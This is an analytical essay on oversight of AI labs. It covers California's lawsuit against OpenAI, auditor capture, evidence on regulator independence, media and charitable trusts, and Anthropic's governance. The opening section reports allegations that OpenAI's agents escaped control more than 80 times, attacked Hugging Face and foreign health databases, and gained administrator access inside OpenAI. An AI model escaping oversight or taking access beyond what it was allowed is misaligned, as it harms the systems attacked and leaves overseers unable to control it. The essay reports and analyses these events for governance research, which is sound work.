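On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and that agents attacked foreign government databases holding health information and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

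According to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The suit relies on general law, not on the 2025 agreement, which expressly leaves both sides' rights in other litigation unchanged. One claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people.

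General law suits this dispute better than the memorandum, which mostly settles who controls OpenAI, contains few rules about how the company must test a model, and sets no penalties. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups, had urged Bonta to revisit the deal after evidence emerged in the Musk trial (EyesOnOpenAI, 2026), but he was able to sue without reopening it.

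The state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and restore money or property gained through unfair competition. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be enormous if the court instead counted every user OpenAI had misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either sum.

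OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the state seems to be singling the company out for a problem that all the leading developers have identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards since the attack (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The complaint about being singled out has some merit, since Anthropic has disclosed break-ins by its own models. Bonta said in September that his office was examining both companies (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*), but the November suit names only OpenAI. Other labs' failures would not excuse OpenAI's, though they may make it harder to prove that OpenAI was unusually careless.

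No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK covered the case. In his November 22 newsletter, Bonta repeated that OpenAI had disregarded red flags, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, but he reported no new step in the litigation.

### What the lawsuit suggests about capture

California had strong economic reasons not to sue OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Bonta sued anyway, which is some evidence that OpenAI has not captured his office. The lawsuit doesn't prove good judgment, because an elected official can also gain by suing an unpopular company.

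The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta's lawyers claim OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to. If the allegation is true, a year of promised meetings and timely information did not give the attorney general what he needed, and even subpoenas yielded little. Withheld information would then be the shared cause in the probability example, since a lab can disable every enforcer at once by withholding the same facts from all of them.

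Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to contact it, the Los Angeles Times reported. Giving employees a direct way to report to the state would help more than adding another committee that depends on management's briefings.

Having the Foundation and the company as defendants in the same case creates another difficulty, because the Foundation is supposed to oversee the company. An SSC member who wrote that the company had ignored a warning might give the state evidence against the Foundation. Lawyers could reasonably advise the committee to put less in writing, just when outsiders most need to know its reasons. Separate lawyers for the two organizations would reduce this pressure, and so would a settlement that gave the Foundation credit for exposing the company's failures.

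Several other enforcers have acted without waiting for California. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman over alleged harms from ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's Office called it the first such case brought by a state (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). By November, at least eight states were suing, according to the Associated Press. On October 14, the Federal Trade Commission also demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic (*OpenAI Report Card*).

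A lab would struggle to capture so many officials in different states and parties. But most of these cases concern harm to ChatGPT's users, so they provide much less overlap in protecting the mission than you would expect from the number of plaintiffs. A company could settle them all by adding protections for teenagers and still neglect the mission when it trained its next model.

### New auditors, and who picks them

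A law requiring outside audits would add an enforcer that a lab could not remove by ending a contract. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI itself called for independent audits in a letter to California's governor, but the *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes the company's own reforms as still voluntary.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent third-party audits of large AI developers. The value of these audits depends largely on what counts as independent. An auditor that owns no shares in a lab may still depend on it for next year's fee, as the auditors in Gujarat depended on the firms they audited.

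An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits. The attorney general would have considered each body's independence from the AI industry before designating it, and could have withdrawn the designation if the body lost that independence. Even with this outside check, developers could have chosen among certifiers, and the legal protection would have made a lenient one more valuable to them. Captured certifiers could also have weakened the courts as an enforcer by granting that protection too easily.

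California's AB 1405 would require auditors to enroll with a state agency and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. A public register makes it easier to identify an auditor with a bad record, but it would not by itself stop a lab from choosing the most lenient auditor listed.

The White House accord of September 2026 applies to more of the leading companies, since Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all signed it. *Forbes* reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It may still help other enforcers, because a company that publicly promises an outside audit and then avoids one gives its critics something specific to complain about. But it is a much weaker barrier to capture than a statute, since a signatory unhappy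 with its auditor can leave.

A law could go further than requiring independence and copy the Gujarat reforms, so that labs neither chose nor directly paid their auditors.

### Choosing the mildest overseer

American banking shows how letting companies choose among overseers can weaken supervision. In March 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved its bank from one federal regulator to another, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being easier on lenders. Both agencies were funded by fees from the banks they supervised, so each had a reason to please them. Less than a year later, Countrywide was so weak that it agreed to a takeover by Bank of America. Congress voted to abolish the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2010.

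In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied leniency by comparing how federal and state supervisors treated the same American banks under the same rules. They could do this because the two supervisors take turns examining many banks on a schedule that the banks do not choose. Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state leniency was associated with more bank failures.

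The researchers found no sign that state supervisors hoped for jobs at the banks. The difference seemed to come partly from state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy, and to some extent from differences in resources. California and Delaware could have the same weakness in overseeing AI labs. The schedule also suggests a remedy, because a bank with a lenient examiner this time knows that a stricter one will come next. Rotating assessors among labs would have a similar effect, if there were enough competent assessors.

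### Conflicting orders and waiting for someone else

Several enforcers can also give a lab incompatible instructions. Suppose the SSC orders OpenAI to delete a dangerous model so that nobody can steal it, while California orders it to preserve the same model as evidence. A rule favoring the more cautious order would not settle this, because both orders are cautious. The enforcers could agree in advance that the lab must lock such a model away under outside supervision until a judge decides.

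A lab can exploit even a small disagreement between enforcers. It might tell the attorney general that the SSC was satisfied, and tell the SSC that the attorney general had raised no objection. Both statements could be true if each office was waiting for the other. The enforcers would discover this quickly if they talked to each other directly, though they would need to protect confidential material and avoid settling on a common view too early.

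Waiting is harder to prevent, because an enforcer who does nothing can say that somebody else was better placed to act. For each kind of problem, one enforcer should therefore have to respond within a fixed time. At OpenAI, the SSC might have three days to decide whether an escape by the company's agents required a halt. If it made no decision by then, both attorneys general would automatically be notified.

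## Do formal protections produce independent conduct?

An enforcer with a long term, a protected seat and its own budget may still do whatever the lab wants. The enforcers at AI labs are too new, and disclose too little, to show how often this happens. But many countries have had independent regulators and central banks for decades, and researchers have compared their formal protections with how they behave.

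### Scoring the rules

Researchers usually measure formal independence with a points system. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored central bank laws in up to 72 countries on 16 items, each from 0 to 1. A governor's term earned 1 point if it was longer than eight years, 0.5 if it was five years, and 0 if it was shorter than four. Other items covered who could dismiss the governor, who had the final word in a policy dispute, and how much the bank could lend to the government. The researchers then combined the items using weights they found plausible.

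A combined score can hide large differences. On the same scale, a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) would average 0.5, with 0 for having a one-year term and 1 for being chosen by the trust's own members. An official appointed by a legislature for five years would also average 0.5, despite having to please politicians rather than colleagues.

The choice of weights is also difficult. Hanretty and Koop's *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* estimates the weights statistically from data on 175 agencies worldwide instead of choosing them. A ban on the agency's head holding other public offices gets almost twelve times as much weight as the source of the agency's money. The method gives weight to rules that tend to occur together in the same statutes, which may not be the rules that prevent capture, so the result doesn't mean that money is unimportant.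 Hanretty and Koop also dropped the question of who appoints the head, because the answers did not fit the pattern of the other items.

### Measuring conduct

Nobody can observe independence directly, so researchers look for signs of it.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | Divide one by the average number of years that a head stays | People leave for many reasons, and an obedient head may stay for years |
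| Vulnerability | Count how often a new government is followed by a new agency head within six months | Some agencies have lived through very few changes of government |
| Ties | Look up an appointee's past jobs, party and family | Someone with ties may act independently, and some ties stay hidden |
| Expert opinion | Ask specialists whether the head was independent | Specialists may infer independence from good results |

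Long service is weak evidence of independence. Suppose half of all enforcers are independent, and 60% of the independent ones stay for ten years, compared with 50% of the obedient ones. An enforcer who has stayed for ten years then has about a 55% chance of being independent, only slightly higher than the 50% for all enforcers.

Short service can also make overseers look more exposed to pressure than they are. The five LTBT trustees who had left by October 2026 had served about fifteen months on average, counting from the announcements of their appointments, while the heads of European regulators typically stay for around five years. The trust's one-year terms explain some of this difference.

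### European regulators

In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) examined 87 regulatory agencies in 17 Western European countries, across seven fields including competition, energy and food safety. They traced the careers of 321 chief executives and combined turnover and vulnerability into one measure of actual independence from politicians.

A long-serving head might simply be obedient. Of the 26 heads who had served for at least twelve years, 18 worked at agencies where no head had been replaced soon after a change of government. The biographies of the rest provided another check. Valfrid Paulsson, the longest-serving head in the sample, ran Sweden's environmental agency and successfully opposed a government plan to dam a river.

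Agencies with stronger formal protections were more independent in practice, but only modestly. A one-standard-deviation increase in the formal score went with an increase of about 0.2 in actual independence, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.82. The rule of law mattered about twice as much. Agencies were also more independent in countries where more parties had to agree before the government could act, since this made it harder for politicians to punish or reward a regulator.

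Greece shows that a statute alone can do little to make a regulator independent. After the March 2004 election, the new government replaced the whole board of the country's financial markets regulator. Hanretty and Koop calculated that for this regulator to be as independent as its German counterpart, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the agency the third-highest level of formal protection in the sample.

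The result is fairly fragile. The raw correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03, and the link appeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between countries, such as the rule of law. The link weakened when they counted replacements within nine or twelve months, rather than six, of a change of government. An earlier and more detailed study of 16 agencies by Martino Maggetti concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence.

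The study is also hard to apply to AI labs because it measured independence from politicians, while a lab's enforcer needs independence from the company it oversees. An agency might even resist politicians better because the industry it regulates supports it. The importance of the rule of law probably does carry over, though. The US inspectors general's right to notice did not help them when a president ignored it, and a trustee's protection likewise depends on whether the lab obeys its charter and whether a court will act if it doesn't.

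### Central banks in rich and developing countries

Cukierman and colleagues checked whether independence made a practical difference by comparing each country's inflation from 1950 to 1989 with their scores for legal independence and with how often the country changed its central bank governor. An independent central bank should be better able to refuse to create money for the government, so inflation should be lower.

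In industrial countries, stronger legal protection for central banks went with lower inflation, while turnover of their governors had no clear link to it. In developing countries, legal protection had no detectable effect, but frequent changes of governor went with much higher inflation. Replacing the governor roughly every two years and three months, instead of every five years, could accompany an estimated rise in inflation from about 11% to about 20%.

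The median legal score was almost the same in both groups of countries. Argentina's law gave the governor a four-year term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, so governors lasted about a year on average.

The result for legal independence in industrial countries came mainly from limits on central bank lending to the government. Rules on appointing and dismissing the governor, on who set policy and on the bank's objectives added little. This evidence is only a correlation, but it is a reason to give an AI lab's enforcer some specific rules to apply, such as a ban on continuing a training run after a monitor fails. A rule like that leaves management less to argue about.

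The researchers found that turnover in one decade helped to predict inflation in the next, but inflation also helped to predict later turnover, so high turnover was not simply a cause of inflation. A central bank that fails to control prices loses public respect, which makes it easier for politicians to replace the governor. Similarly, a safety committee that missed a serious accident might lose the standing it needs to resist management.

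### How appointments can undo the protections

Later researchers looked more closely at who gets the protected jobs. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) examined about 700 senior appointments to more than 100 agencies in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013, and recorded whether each appointee had ties to a governing party, such as having been a minister, candidate or political aide.

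In the fifth of appointments where formal independence was lowest, 14% of appointees had such ties, compared with 35% in the fifth where it was highest. The pattern remained after he allowed for differences between countries and agencies. His explanation is that politicians who cannot give a regulator orders have more reason to choose someone who already agrees with them.

Formal protection still has some value. In *Credibility Versus Control*, Ennser-Jedenastik followed the careers of 300 chief executives at 100 agencies. Strong formal independence protected heads with ties to the opposition from early removal. Where formal independence was weak, those ties made a head less likely to stay in office. The rules therefore seem to keep independent people in office once appointed, but also to encourage politicians to avoid appointing them.

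Central banks show a similar pattern. Many countries had strengthened the legal independence of their central banks, but Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025) found in *(In)dependent Central Banks* that appointments of governors had not become more independent. They studied 317 appointments in 57 countries from 1985 to 2020. They looked for ties to the government, read press coverage from around the time of each appointment, and surveyed economists outside the central banks.

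In countries where the central bank also controlled monetary policy, political appointments were more common where laws were meant to protect the governor. Control over the job had become more valuable once governments could no longer set interest rates. This association was weaker in countries trying to join the European Union or receiving support from the International Monetary Fund, which suggests that an outside body can discourage politicians from getting around a reform.

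The appointments seem to have mattered for conduct too. Economists who judged a governor independent when appointed also tended to think the governor had behaved independently in office. More independent governors presided over slightly lower inflation, but this may be because governments make more political appointments when the economy is already in trouble. The definition of a political appointment is also quite broad, because it includes governors who merely share the ruling party's ideology.

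Officials can still face political pressure after they are appointed. SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline* describes a study of 118 central banks. In an average year during the 2010s, about 10% of them faced such pressure, including some with strong legal independence.

Selecting a lab's overseers becomes a bigger problem as the other safeguards improve. If OpenAI gave the chair of its Safety and Security Committee a ten-year term and a large budget, the company's management would have much more to gain from choosing an agreeable chair.

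### Three media companies

Regulators and central banks get their powers from the state. Three media companies resemble AI labs more closely, because each gave a private body the job of protecting editorial independence inside a business that had to make money.

Rupert Murdoch's News International bought *The Times* and *The Sunday Times* in 1981. To get the British government's consent, it gave legal undertakings that strengthened the role of the papers' independent national directors. There would be six, and a majority would have to approve the hiring or firing of either editor. They would also decide disputes between an editor and the owner. Existing independent directors had to approve new ones. The company paid them, and they could serve for a long time. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper, for example, served from 1974, under the previous owner, until 1988. Breaking the undertakings could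 be a criminal offence, a stronger sanction than any in OpenAI's agreement with California.

The protections were tested within about a year, after Harold Evans, the new editor of *The Times*, fell out with Murdoch over the paper's politics and spending. In March 1982 Murdoch asked him to resign, and Evans did so after holding out for about a week. Evans maintained that Murdoch had broken his promises. Murdoch later told a public inquiry that Evans's staff had been close to revolt, and some senior journalists had wanted Evans to go. Because Evans resigned, the independent directors never had to vote on whether Murdoch could dismiss him.

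The directors had also missed a transfer of the two papers' titles. According to Evans's memoir *Good Times, Bad Times* (1983), News International had moved ownership of the titles out of the company on whose board the directors sat, without first asking them. It reversed the transfer after the news came out.

Murdoch made a similar promise when his company News Corp bought Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, in 2007. A special committee of five outsiders had to approve hiring or firing the top editors. The buyer and seller agreed on the first members, who would choose their successors. News Corp paid them $100,000 a year each. The committee could publish its views in the paper and go to court to enforce the agreement.

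In April 2008, about four months after the sale closed, the *Journal*'s managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned with a severance package after News Corp's executives told him they wanted a change. He wrote to the staff that the new owners should have an editor of their choosing. The committee learned of his resignation only after he had agreed to go. It complained publicly that News Corp should have involved it sooner, but the following month it approved News Corp's choice of successor, Robert Thomson. None of the members' terms had ended by then, so the length of their terms cannot explain what happened.

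The third body protects the news agency Reuters from potential owners. When Reuters listed its shares in 1984, it gave one special share to a separate company, now called the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company. If an unapproved shareholder acquires too large a stake, the special share can carry enough votes to defeat that shareholder. The company's directors, known as trustees, serve five-year terms for up to fifteen years. A nomination committee vets the candidates, and its members have included judges of the European Court of Human Rights. Thomson Reuters pays the trustees' costs.

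The Reuters trustees faced their main test in 2007, when the Canadian publisher Thomson offered to buy the company. The Thomson family's holding company would own about 53% of the combined business. One of the trust's founding principles was that Reuters should never pass into the hands of any single interest, and no shareholder was supposed to hold 15% or more. The trustees could have blocked the deal, but they approved it after the family's company promised to support the principles. Their chair, Pehr Gyllenhammar, said that "the future of Reuters takes precedence over the principles", because the principles would mean nothing if Reuters were too weak to survive.

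| | Times Newspapers | Dow Jones | Thomson Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Existing independent directors approve new ones | Buyer and seller agree on the first five, who then choose successors | Nomination committee with outside judges |
| Terms | Long service possible | None had ended before the test | Five years, renewable up to fifteen |
| Money | From the company | From the company | From the company |
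| Main power | Approve hiring and firing of editors | Approve hiring and firing of top editors | Outvote an unapproved large shareholder |
| Test | Evans, 1982 | Brauchli, 2008 | Thomson's offer, 2007 |
| Result | Editor resigned without a vote | Editor resigned before the committee knew | Trustees approved the takeover |

### Information, remedies and willingness to act

The Dow Jones committee did not know that executives were pressing Brauchli to leave, so it missed the chance to speak to him before he signed anything. But earlier information alone probably would not have saved his job. At Times Newspapers, Evans's dispute with Murdoch was public for several days, and he still left without a vote by the independent directors.

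Both bodies also lacked a remedy when an owner persuaded an editor to resign, because they could veto only a dismissal. Severance pay makes an editor easier to persuade, and the editor may reasonably doubt that the job is worth keeping once the owner wants someone else. The agreements could have treated a resignation the owner had asked for as a dismissal, and delayed any severance until the independent body had interviewed the editor.

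A lab can avoid a veto over model releases in much the same way. If it uses a dangerous model only inside the company, there may be no release to veto. The enforcer's approval therefore needs to cover internal use too.

The independent bodies had more success when the owner had to do something that required their approval. James Harding resigned as editor of *The Times* in December 2012, after learning that News Corp wanted a new editor. The company chose John Witherow, then editor of *The Sunday Times*, to replace him. The independent directors worried that this was a step towards merging the two papers, so they withheld their approval. Witherow served as acting editor for about eight months before they confirmed him.

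The Dow Jones committee had the same kind of power in 2008, when it could have refused to approve Thomson until News Corp agreed to better terms for the future. Instead it approved him within about a month of Brauchli's departure, so unwillingness seems to have mattered as well as a lack of information.

The Reuters trustees knew about the takeover before it happened and could have stopped it, but they allowed it. Their decision was not necessarily a sign of capture, because Reuters had been through serious financial trouble and the trustees could reasonably believe that a richer owner would protect its journalism better. An enforcer that gives way after weighing the alternatives is doing its job, even if others think it chose wrongly. But an AI lab's enforcer could use the same reasoning to approve almost anything, since a lab can always claim that it must stay competitive to carry out its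 mission.

In the two disputes over editors, the most important missing feature was a suitable remedy. Early information is useful mainly when the enforcer can act on it. The enforcer's willingness to act is harder to judge, because a body without a remedy has little reason to start a fight it expects to lose.

### What the comparisons can't settle

Three cases are far too few to show how often such bodies work, and two of them involved the same owner. They are also well known because something went wrong or was at stake. A protection that deters interference leaves little evidence. If Murdoch had ever decided against removing an editor because he expected the independent directors to object, outsiders would probably never have learned of it.

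The larger studies have a different problem because countries choose their own laws, a criticism set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*. A country that already wants stable prices may create an independent central bank for that reason, so the law and the low inflation would have the same cause.

Comparing AI labs with and without strong formal protections could make the protections look very effective even if they do nothing. Suppose half of all labs respect their enforcers and half don't. Enforcers act independently 90% of the time at the respectful labs and 40% at the others, whatever the formal rules are. If 80% of respectful labs adopt strong protections but only 30% of the others do, enforcers will act independently about 76% of the time at protected labs and 51% at unprotected ones.

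The error could also run the other way. A lab with a poor reputation may adopt strong protections to reassure the public, as distrusted governments may do with their regulators. If 80% of the disrespectful labs adopted the protections and only 30% of the respectful ones did, the figures would be about 54% at protected labs and 79% at unprotected ones, making useless rules look harmful. This might partly explain why Hanretty and Koop found almost no correlation before they adjusted for the rule of law.

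Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, but respect for an enforcer is hard to measure, especially inside a private company. An experiment like the one in Gujarat would avoid this problem, but nobody is likely to assign governance rules to AI labs at random. The best substitute may be to follow one enforcer before and after a rule changes. Researchers could do this at OpenAI if the company published the SSC's past decisions and then gave the committee's chair a fixed term.

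## When does a protected enforcer become an unaccountable guardian?

A lab that adopted all the safeguards described so far could not easily dismiss an enforcer, cut the enforcer's funding or withhold information, even if the enforcer did the job badly. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call the people who oversee OpenAI and Anthropic "agents without principals", meaning that they act for others but answer to nobody.

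The worry amounts to a short argument:

1. The mission needs an enforcer that the lab cannot control.
2. Whatever stops the lab from controlling the enforcer also stops anyone from correcting it.
3. Enforcers can make mistakes or serve themselves.
4. Therefore, a fully insulated enforcer is unsafe.

Labs sometimes restrain themselves, which casts some doubt on the need for an enforcer. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the Berkeley law scholar Stavros Gadinis says that agreement between Anthropic's founders and its trust helped delay Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, for several months. But he adds that they felt they were ahead of their competitors at the time. The mission needs an enforcer mainly when restraint is expensive, and the Mythos delay is weak evidence of what a lab would do then. Fried and Reiter raise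 a different doubt, that guarding one or two labs may achieve little if unguarded labs take the business they give up. That limits what an enforcer can do for the world, but it doesn't mean a lab would keep its promises without one.

Ben & Jerry's shows that enforcers can fail. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about twenty years the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several US states sold Unilever securities, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently.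 In what Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", the directors had hurt investors and ended up further from their own goal.

They put OpenAI's 2023 board in the same category, because firing Altman nearly destroyed the company and most of the directors lost their seats. Two cases can't show how often guardians fail, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The OpenAI board might also have done better if it had explained itself. Still, the argument requires only that guardians can fail, and these cases are enough to show that.

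The claim that blocking the lab's control also blocks correction is the weakest, because it assumes that only the lab can correct an enforcer. A court can remove a trustee even when the company cannot, and an attorney general can sue a board even when stockholders cannot. The claim is partly right because these outside correctors rely on the lab or the enforcer for facts, and the lab can lobby them. They may also need correcting, but this doesn't require an endless chain of overseers, because each body answers to a different one. An attorney general can ask a court to remove an enforcer, and voters can replace the attorney general.

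The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that an enforcer is unsafe if *nobody* can correct it. A designer has to find correctors who gain nothing from weakening the mission.

### When independence works better than accountability

In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole asked when officials should face re-election and when they should be independent. In their model, an official makes two decisions, and an accountable official faces an election between them. The official knows which option is better for the public, while the public only thinks one is more likely to be right. Some officials want what is best for the public and others want the opposite, and voters can't tell them apart in advance.

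An accountable official who badly wants to keep the job will choose the popular option even when it is wrong, because voters would take an unpopular choice as a sign of a bad official. Let $\pi$ be the chance that an official shares the public's interests, and $p$ the chance that the popular option is right. An independent official makes $2\pi$ good decisions out of two on average. An official who panders before the election and does as they like afterwards makes $p+\pi$. If voters always found out about a mistake before the election, even a bad official who wanted to stay would make the right first decision, and the average would be $1+\pi$.

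The table uses invented values, with $p$ at 60%.

| Arrangement | Good decisions out of two, if 80% of officials are well-meaning | If 55% are |
|---|---|---|
| Independent official | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Accountable official who panders | 1.4 | 1.15 |
| The public decides for itself | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Accountable official, and voters learn of every mistake in time | 1.8 | 1.55 |

Independence does well in the first column only because most of the officials are good and voters don't see results in time. It is the worst of the four when officials are poorly chosen.

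Maskin and Tirole concluded that independence is most useful when the public knows little about the right decision, when learning more is expensive, and when results are slow to appear. An AI lab's enforcer largely meets the first two conditions, since few outsiders can judge a safety evaluation and running another one costs a lot. The third holds only partly. An accident can expose a bad approval within weeks, but a bad refusal may never come to light, because nobody learns what an unreleased model would have done.

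The model also assumes that accountable officials answer to the people whose welfare is at stake. An enforcer whom the lab can dismiss answers to the lab instead, and the "popular" choice is whichever one the lab prefers. So even where the model favors accountability, it doesn't support letting the lab hire and fire its own enforcer.

It doesn't support leaving an enforcer alone either, because nobody knows how likely a given trustee or committee member is to put the mission first. Maskin and Tirole also argued that independent officials should have less discretion than accountable ones. For an AI lab, that suggests an enforcer who can stop a release but can't run the company.

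### The trustees of the Bishop Estate

Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop, who died in 1884, left most of her Hawaiian land in trust to support the Kamehameha Schools. Her will provided for five trustees and asked the justices of Hawaii's Supreme Court to fill vacancies. By the 1990s the trust, known as the Bishop Estate, was worth billions of dollars. Trustees could serve until age 70, and each took roughly $800,000 or more a year in commissions on the estate's revenue.

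On paper, this body was well insulated from outside control. Judges chose its trustees, no company or politician could dismiss them, and it had a permanent endowment. But the posts paid so well that powerful people wanted them, and by 1997 the trustees included a former speaker of the state's House and a former president of its Senate.

Samuel King, a federal judge, and Randall Roth, a law professor, described what followed in their book *Broken Trust* (2006). Trustees ran parts of the estate as personal territories, and some had invested their own money in a gas venture that the estate had also invested in. Lokelani Lindsey, the trustee in charge of the schools, interfered in them so heavily that students, teachers and alumni marched in protest.

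Students and their parents generally could not sue the trustees, although the trust existed for the children's benefit. Suing was mainly up to the state's attorney general, though trustees could also sue one another. In August 1997 King, Roth and three other prominent residents published their allegations in a Honolulu newspaper. The attorney general, Margery Bronster, investigated and asked a court to remove trustees, while two trustees brought their own case against Lindsey. In April 1999 the state Senate refused to confirm Bronster for another term.

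By then the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was threatening to end the estate's tax exemption unless the trustees left. On May 6, 1999, a judge permanently removed Lindsey in a lawsuit brought by her colleagues. The next day a probate judge temporarily removed four trustees, including Lindsey, and accepted the fifth's resignation. The other three gave up their posts permanently before the end of the year.

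Removal came 21 months after the newspaper article, even though the abuses were public and several people had the right to sue. It probably succeeded because the enforcers had overlapping authority. The state's politicians could end Bronster's career as attorney general, but they had no similar power over the IRS.

Hawaii's experience is also a reason not to rely too much on distinguished appointers. The justices who chose the trustees might later have had to judge them, and most of the justices stopped choosing trustees in December 1997. The probate court now appoints trustees with the help of a screening committee, and they serve five-year terms for much lower pay. A modest salary can help protect a mission because it makes the post less attractive to people who want it for the money.

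Pennsylvania used an agreement to restrain a similar body, the Hershey Trust, which has about 80% of the votes in the Hershey chocolate company and uses its income to support a school. According to Fried and Reiter, its trustees choose their own successors. In July 2016, after the state had investigated the trust's governance, its board agreed with the attorney general's office to limit members to ten years of service and to restrict their pay. A term limit makes long-serving members leave without anyone having to prove wrongdoing.

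Attorneys general can also get things wrong. In 2002 an earlier Pennsylvania attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the Hershey Trust from selling the company. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008) that stopping the sale cost stockholders about $2.7 billion, part of which the trust itself lost. Local people feared the sale would cost them their jobs, but the trust's purpose was to benefit schoolchildren. An attorney general would face much the same conflict if an AI enforcer's decision threatened jobs in the state.

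### Whom do Anthropic's rules protect?

When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, its rules protected two groups from ordinary stockholders. One is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects and removes four of the seven directors. The other is the seven co-founders, who hold their Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of general votes, which also count in electing the other three directors.

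Only the trust is a mission enforcer. The founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, so Founder LLC mostly insulates the lab's leaders.

Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, as Financial Express explained, so any four can direct the whole 50.1%. Each founder also holds ordinary Class A shares, the kind that the public can buy, which carry another 1.6% of the votes after the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together, the founders have about 61% of the general votes but only about 22% of the Class A shares.

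Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Their votes let them reject a takeover or an investor campaign that would sacrifice safety for profit. They have also pledged 80% of their company shares to charity. Founders leave the LLC if they quit, die or sell too many shares, and they can also be removed for "cause". The special share starts to expire when two or fewer founders or their successors remain.

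On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make sure models were safe: "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure". NPR put each founder's stake at more than $20 billion, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost a founder more than $2 billion, including about $400 million not pledged to charity. Founders could still keep the promise, but the temptation to break it is large, and nobody outside their circle can take away the Class F votes if they give in.

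Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and the individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The company also said that new share issues will not dilute the special voting rights. The warning is for investors, but the founders' interests may also differ from the public's.

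All seven co-founders and a majority of voting stockholders can together dissolve the trust, according to NPR. The Harvard law scholar Roberto Tallarita told NPR that founders and employees might ally to neutralize the trustees during a fight over a model's safety. Any one founder could prevent this by refusing. The trust is therefore well protected against outside investors but much less so against a united management.

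The trust's power over the board also exempts Anthropic from a Nasdaq rule. The exchange, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to oversee the choice of board candidates. It exempts a "controlled company", meaning one where a single person, group or organization controls the election of directors, and Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic uses the exemption for its nominating committee, whose members include its president, Daniela Amodei. The trust is supposed to be independent of management, but its power over the board gives Anthropic the legal grounds to put its president on the committee that looks for directors.

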